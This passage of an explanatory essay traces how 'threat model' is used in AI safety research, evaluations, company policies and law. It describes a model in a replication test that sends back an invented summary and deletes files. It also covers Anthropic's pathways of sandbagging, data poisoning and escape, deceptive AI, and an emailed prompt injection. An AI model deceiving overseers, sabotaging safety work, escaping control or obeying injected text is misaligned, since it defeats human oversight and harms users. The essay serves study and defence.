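The critic of DeepMind's consensus had also complained that it contained too many assumptions, since a story with fewer should be more probable. One of DeepMind's authors replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which is not useful. The author thought a detail was worth adding if the story remained likely with it and it gave researchers something to work on, and that deliberate deception met both conditions. The author guessed that a catastrophe from misaligned AI was about 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not. A system that deceives people on purpose must also in some sense know that its designers want something else, so researchers could try to extract that knowledge, which should be easier than teaching the system everything people value.

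The critic doubted that there would always be such knowledge to extract. People often deceive others by first deceiving themselves, and a network could also pick up habits that mislead people without ever computing that it is misleading them. The author still thought researchers could reasonably hope to notice. Neither had evidence that settled the matter, and the 20-to-1 figure was a guess. But whether such knowledge exists affects what an interpretability researcher should look for, and the disagreement about it would not have shown up in a vaguer story.

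### How far to trust a single story

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) sent the questionnaire behind *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Earlier surveys, which Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes, had asked how likely an AI catastrophe was. This one asked people to suppose that one had happened and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause:

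- one hostile AI system quickly becomes powerful enough to dominate the world
- many AI systems end up seeking influence, and people lose control
- AI systems pursue easily measured goals in place of what people want
- AI makes a war between humans worse
- someone deliberately misuses AI
- something else happens

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "something else". The medians for the named scenarios were similar even though respondents did not all think the scenarios equally likely. About 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less, while every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

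For someone with the median view, a project that eliminated a 12.5% scenario and changed nothing else would remove an eighth of the risk. A project that made every scenario a fifth less likely would remove more. However, this comparison depends on how finely one divides the threats. The median respondent's total for the first three scenarios, all of which involve misaligned AI, was 50%, so a broader threat model that combined them would cover half the risk.

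Clarke and colleagues told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". Some of the scenarios overlapped. Their definition of an AI catastrophe included a nuclear war that a well-behaved AGI would have prevented, and it is unclear whether respondents realised this. The answers are also from 2020, well before today's AI systems. Even so, the results give a reason to be modest about relying on a single scenario. Almost all the scenarios other than the first had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and most of the "something else" scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up. A researcher who had committed to the leading scenario a few years earlier would have missed most of the list.

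A project can also reduce the risk described by one threat model and increase the risk described by another. In a comment on *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*, the published summary of his draft, Nanda says that much of the safety work at AI companies consists of aligning language models with human feedback. He mostly counts this as work on "you get what you measure", because people can judge things that are hard to put into a formula, so their feedback gives a system a better target than a simple score. In Cotra's threat model, however, human feedback teaches "Alex" to deceive its evaluators. Someone who judged this work by only one of these threat models would miss either its benefit or its danger.

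### Starting from something else

Nanda distinguishes five approaches to alignment, one of which is addressing threat models. He expected people to find his categories "reasonable but controversial". He abandoned the full draft and now labels it as extremely out of date, but it is still a useful guide to the alternatives.

Some researchers look for work that should help in many futures. Nanda's main example is interpretability. If researchers understood what happens inside a neural network, they might catch a misaligned system before anyone released it, and rival developers might find it easier to trust each other's AI. Researchers can agree on the next experiment even if they disagree completely about how a catastrophe would happen. A case built from many rough arguments is also less likely to fail because of one mistake than a chain of reasoning from a single scenario. However, this approach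 is less rigorous, and Nanda warns that "robustly good" work may still do more harm than good.

Interpretability can also be basic science. The researchers on Chris Olah's "circuits" project try to break neural networks into understandable parts, and they worked out how an image network detects curves. That work doesn't require a story about AGI, but researchers soon need at least a rough one if they want to know whether understanding curve detectors will ever help prevent a catastrophe. Nanda thought that most broadly useful work also addresses particular threat models, and that the two approaches lie on a spectrum.

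Other researchers believe that the field is too confused for either approach. If nobody can say clearly what "intelligence", "values" or "alignment" mean, then any threat model that uses these words is confused too, however likely its story seems, and the first job is to clarify the concepts. As a small example, Victoria Krakovna had difficulty classifying Soares's newer story because honesty might not be a coherent concept. But conceptual work has no obvious end, and companies will not wait for it.

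Researchers can also start from a design for safe AGI. In "debate", for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Christiano was looking for an algorithm that should work on paper for powerful systems and that companies could adopt, and he put the chance that one was possible at about 50%. Finally, people can focus on recruiting and training more researchers. This makes most sense if the right projects will become clear only in the last few years before AGI, when the field will need many capable people at once.

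### Planning over shorter periods

People also use threat models to explain their work to others. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) said that working on AI safety at Google DeepMind often required discussing specific worries and threat models with senior executives and other companies. Saying that interpretability seems good for many reasons is unlikely to satisfy an executive.

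Shah still reasons from stories, but over a shorter period than his 2021 definition suggests. In the interview with Wiblin, quoted by a commenter under *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, he says that his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead and is not trying to forecast every problem that AI development will ever bring. Over such a short period, much of the development model describes how companies already train their systems, which researchers can check.

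The risk model is harder to check. Shah told 80,000 Hours that intermediate aims such as gaining resources or avoiding modification are mostly a good idea whatever a system's goal is, so well-aligned systems will pursue them too. Many catastrophe stories include an AI that resists changes to its values, but seeing an AI do this is weak evidence for those stories, because it would also happen in stories that end well.

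According to Wiblin, Shah expects people to see problems coming. If so, researchers can increasingly start from observed misbehaviour instead of imagined catastrophes. But Shah sees some remaining risk when AI systems first become powerful enough to take over, because they may then behave differently. Researchers cannot safely test this, so they still have to imagine how a catastrophe could happen at that point.

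## How the term spread to model evaluations, company policies and regulation

In a 2023 talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, Beth Barnes proposed a way to turn stories of AI catastrophe into tests of existing models. Her evaluation group is now called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. She thought someone should have the job of looking at each new model and deciding whether it was going to kill us, and her group was trying to take on that job.

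For each generation of models, the evaluators would start with a threat model in the scenario sense: the most plausible path from that model to an existential catastrophe. They would ask why people might wrongly think the model was safe, and what abilities it would need to follow the path. Then they would build a test for those abilities. If the model failed the test, they could rule out that path and any other that needed the same abilities.

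If a model can't rent a computer, that is enough to rule out a scenario in which it copies itself onto rented computers. But being able to rent one doesn't necessarily make the model dangerous, because the scenario has other steps.

Barnes expected that if developers released a catastrophic model, it would be because they mistakenly believed it was safe, or because they thought a competitor was about to do something just as dangerous. A good test would correct the mistaken belief. It would also reduce the competitive pressure, because companies could agree in advance on what to do if a model passed.

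### Testing for autonomous replication

In 2023 the group was testing for autonomous replication, that is, whether someone could get a model, with extra training if necessary, to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown on the open internet. Many threat models included a stage like this, whether they began with a stolen model or with a company that failed to notice one rogue agent among millions of customers. Barnes also thought this ability would probably come before more exotic ones, since a model that can rapidly redesign itself ought to be able to make a small change to its own software without breaking it.

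The evaluators connected a model to a short program that let it run commands on a server, write out its reasoning and delegate parts of a task to new copies of itself. One task was to improve this program so that it showed the model how much more text it could take in. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then one of the most capable public models, made a reasonable start by delegating to a copy of itself the search for code that already dealt with that limit. The copy searched the file and found nothing, but reported matches and sent back an invented summary. The model also tended to delete all the files on its server. Barnes did not think extra training alone could enable the model to complete the task.

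Barnes listed threats that this test would miss. A model with narrow scientific skills might help someone build a biological weapon even if it could not manage a server. A model that chats with a huge number of people might influence them all in the same direction without ever completing a task by itself. The test also needed people to simulate the outside world whenever the real action would have been a crime, and to judge whether the model had succeeded. This made the test expensive and subjective. The subjectivity worried her more, because she hoped such tests would become the basis for industry standards and regulation.

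Barnes felt safe with text-davinci-003 only because it wasn't able to take over the world. It did not refuse to do so. She expected that evaluators would eventually need evidence about what a capable model was inclined to do, which is harder to get than evidence about its abilities because a deceptive model may behave well until it has an opportunity to do harm.

By 2026 it was getting harder to argue that models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities. In February Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated AI research threshold in its safety policy. But it added that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage.

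### What companies call a threat model

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. These frameworks are companies' published policies on which AI capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, one hope was that such policies would increase efforts to "tie capabilities to threat models".

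The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July explains the term in two ways. Near the start, it describes threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". Nine pages later, it refers to "catastrophic risks (i.e., threat models)". These are different things. Burglary, for example, is a risk, while a thief climbing through the kitchen window is a specific way it might happen.

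The policy sets thresholds for four threats. Sorting each one into an actor, a capability, a sequence of steps and a harm shows how much of a story it contains:

| Threat | Actor | Capability | Steps | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | People with basic technical training | Gives them significant help | Make or obtain a weapon, then use it | Potentially catastrophic damage |
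| New types of chemical or biological weapon | A well-funded team | Replaces scarce experts | From design and testing to release | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The AI system itself | Works autonomously, with some subterfuge | Sabotage, such as tampering with the training of later models | Much higher odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Automated research | None named | Does the work of top research teams, or greatly speeds it up | Faster AI progress brings on the other threats sooner | Threats to international security and sudden shifts in power |

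The entry on new weapons is the most complete. Anthropic revised that threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", so the threshold followed from the story, as in Barnes's method. In the entry on misalignment, the adversary is the company's own product, and the harm is a change in the odds of something worse. The entry on automated research gives a reason to worry, but it is too thin to count as a story because it has no actor and does not specify who would use the results or for what.

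Anthropic goes into more detail in the Risk Reports that its policy now requires every three to six months. *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long chapter headed "Autonomy threat model 1: Misalignment in high-stakes settings", which divides this threat into eight pathways. In one, a model deliberately does poor work on safety research. In others, it poisons the training data of future models, escapes to computers outside the company's control, or undermines decisions inside a major government. Each pathway is closer to what Shah meant by a threat model than the chapter's overall threat is. Shah also wanted an account of how the AI gets built, but Anthropic can leave that out because it has already built the models.

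The chapter's argument has eight claims. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", means that little of the risk comes from pathways not on the list. Anyone who uses Barnes's method to show that a model is safe needs a claim like this, since a model's failure on a test rules out only the pathways somebody thought of. The claim is hard to support. One reader who worked through the argument found it unsatisfying because it amounted to Anthropic having tried its best to think of other pathways. In the 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers, the median answer was higher for "something else" than for any named scenario.

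Google DeepMind, whose safety team sorted ten threat models in 2022, uses different words in its own policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*. The current version, 3.1, has sections on "Risk Identification" and "Inherent Risk Assessment". Its thresholds are called "critical capability levels", a name that emphasizes the capability, which is only one of the four parts. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions of these levels to identify the critical threats that need the strictest measures.

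### One published scenario in four parts

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Meta uses "threat modelling" for the activity and "threat scenario" for its output, and that it writes such scenarios for each catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent.

In one of these outcomes, which Meta calls "Cyber 1", an AI system breaks into the network of a large, well-defended company and carries out the whole attack without human help. The harm is a ransom demand or the wholesale theft of the company's most valuable secrets. The techniques Meta lists, in no fixed order, include getting into the network, gaining extra privileges, moving from machine to machine, finding sensitive data and copying it out. The capability is professional-level skill at "capture the flag" contests, in which hackers break into deliberately vulnerable systems.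 The model must reliably complete complex ones.

Meta describes the victim of the attack more exactly than the attacker. The victim's software is fully up to date, and its staff need more than a password to log in. Security engineers would find this description familiar because it specifies what the attacker has to get past. Meta does not say who the attacker is, but it says the attack must cost much less than hiring criminals on the black market, or take little time, which suggests someone who could otherwise have paid for it.

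The scenario also suggests using hard capture-the-flag contests as a test, because a model that does badly in them probably can't run the whole attack by itself. Such a model might still help a human hacker with one difficult step, but Cyber 1 covers only complete automation.

### How much the companies publish

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for the language model developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

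Some of the criteria concern "risk modelling", by which Stelling and colleagues mean working out how a risk turns into harm. Shah's "risk model" served the same purpose, but only for AGI and existential catastrophe. Meta scored highest on these criteria, with 41%, followed by the AI company xAI with 31%. The others scored between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete scenarios or causal pathways. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI had broken the path to harm into five steps, which the assessors considered the best practice in the industry. No company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were. Almost none described any way of looking for new kinds of risk, so the doubt about Claim 7 applies well beyond Anthropic.

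Cohere left out the risks of AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, partly because studies of these risks were "often lacking clear theoretical threat models". It is reasonable to ask for evidence, but a company that is supposed to write threat models can't cite their absence for long.

The scores measure only what companies published, so a company with careful private analysis but a short public policy scores badly. A company that publishes a good scenario also may not act on it. xAI came second for risk modelling but last for its measures to reduce risk, with 5%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that SaferAI scored.

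Companies leave out some of the detail on purpose. Anthropic's stated reasons for redacting its Risk Reports include legal duties, trade secrets, privacy and the danger that someone could use the information to cause harm. The last reason applies especially to threat models, since a precise account of how to build a weapon with a model's help is useful to anyone who wants to build one. But public safety explains only part of what is missing, because a company could publish its estimate of how likely a scenario is without helping anyone carry it out, and xAI evidently thought it could safely publish five steps.

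Outside reviewers can sometimes see material that the public cannot. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August chapter using only the company's internal version of the report. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by AI governance researchers at GovAI, calls the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but points out that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

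### The terms in the law

The European Union and California have given these frameworks legal weight, and both build their rules around kinds of risk. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI that poses "systemic risks". As Stelling and colleagues explain, developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

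California's law also defines catastrophic risk using specific thresholds. Anthropic uses the same phrase in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but says it intends the plain meaning there and addresses the statutory definition in separate documents. A company can therefore use a term differently in its voluntary policy than in its documents for regulators.

Loose wording becomes a practical problem once a company can be fined for breaking its promises. Suppose a company promises to assess "all relevant threat models". If a threat model is a broad risk such as biological weapons, a few paragraphs on each might be enough. If it is a specific path with an actor, a capability, steps and a harm, the company has promised far more work, and outsiders can check whether that work was done.

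### Lists of dangers and lists of attackers

Outside these policies, "threat model" often means only a category of risk, with none of the structure the policies give it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) said that Anthropic's August report discussed two "AI risk categories" called Threat Model 1 and Threat Model 2. People in the field use the term this way too. In October 2024 Dragan said she thought about threat models in four categories: misuse, systemic risks, accidents, and "optimized misalignment", in which an AI system competently pursues the wrong goal.

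An AI safety course at MIT uses the term even more loosely. *Week 4* of its 2026 programme is titled "Threat Models". Students begin with the general claims that a highly capable AI need not have good values and that many different goals would lead it to protect itself and gather resources. They then cover bioterrorism, cyberwarfare, concentration of power and the gradual loss of human influence, and finish with a story about how several of these might unfold over the next few years. Only that story is clearly a threat model in Shah's sense. The opening claims are premises that many such stories share. The title works well enough for a week of reading about what could go wrong, but an evaluator couldn't build a test from "concentration of power" without first working out who concentrates it and what they need from an AI model.

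The attacker sense remains in use alongside these others, sometimes within the same company. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy so that one of its security standards no longer required protection against sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. The footnote excludes certain attackers, as Internet engineers do when they state a threat model.

Eric Rescorla, one of the engineers who co-wrote the 2003 guidelines for Internet standards, released a working draft in July 2026 titled *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. Rescorla (2026) writes that a threat model describes the attackers who might try to subvert a system, their capabilities and their objective. He then discusses the parties to an AI system who may have reason to distrust one another: the company that runs the model, the sources of its training data, its customers, and the outside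 data and services it uses. For instance, someone might email hidden instructions to a person whose AI assistant summarises messages. The attacker has no access to the victim's computer and can only supply text to the assistant, but that may be enough to make it send out the victim's other emails.

An AI assistant undermines the 2003 guidelines' assumption that the computers at either end of a connection are secure, because anyone who can get the assistant to read their text may be able to control what it does. Rescorla's chapter on the threat model also covers the danger that AI systems behave unpredictably even when everyone involved means well. He says the best current practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do.
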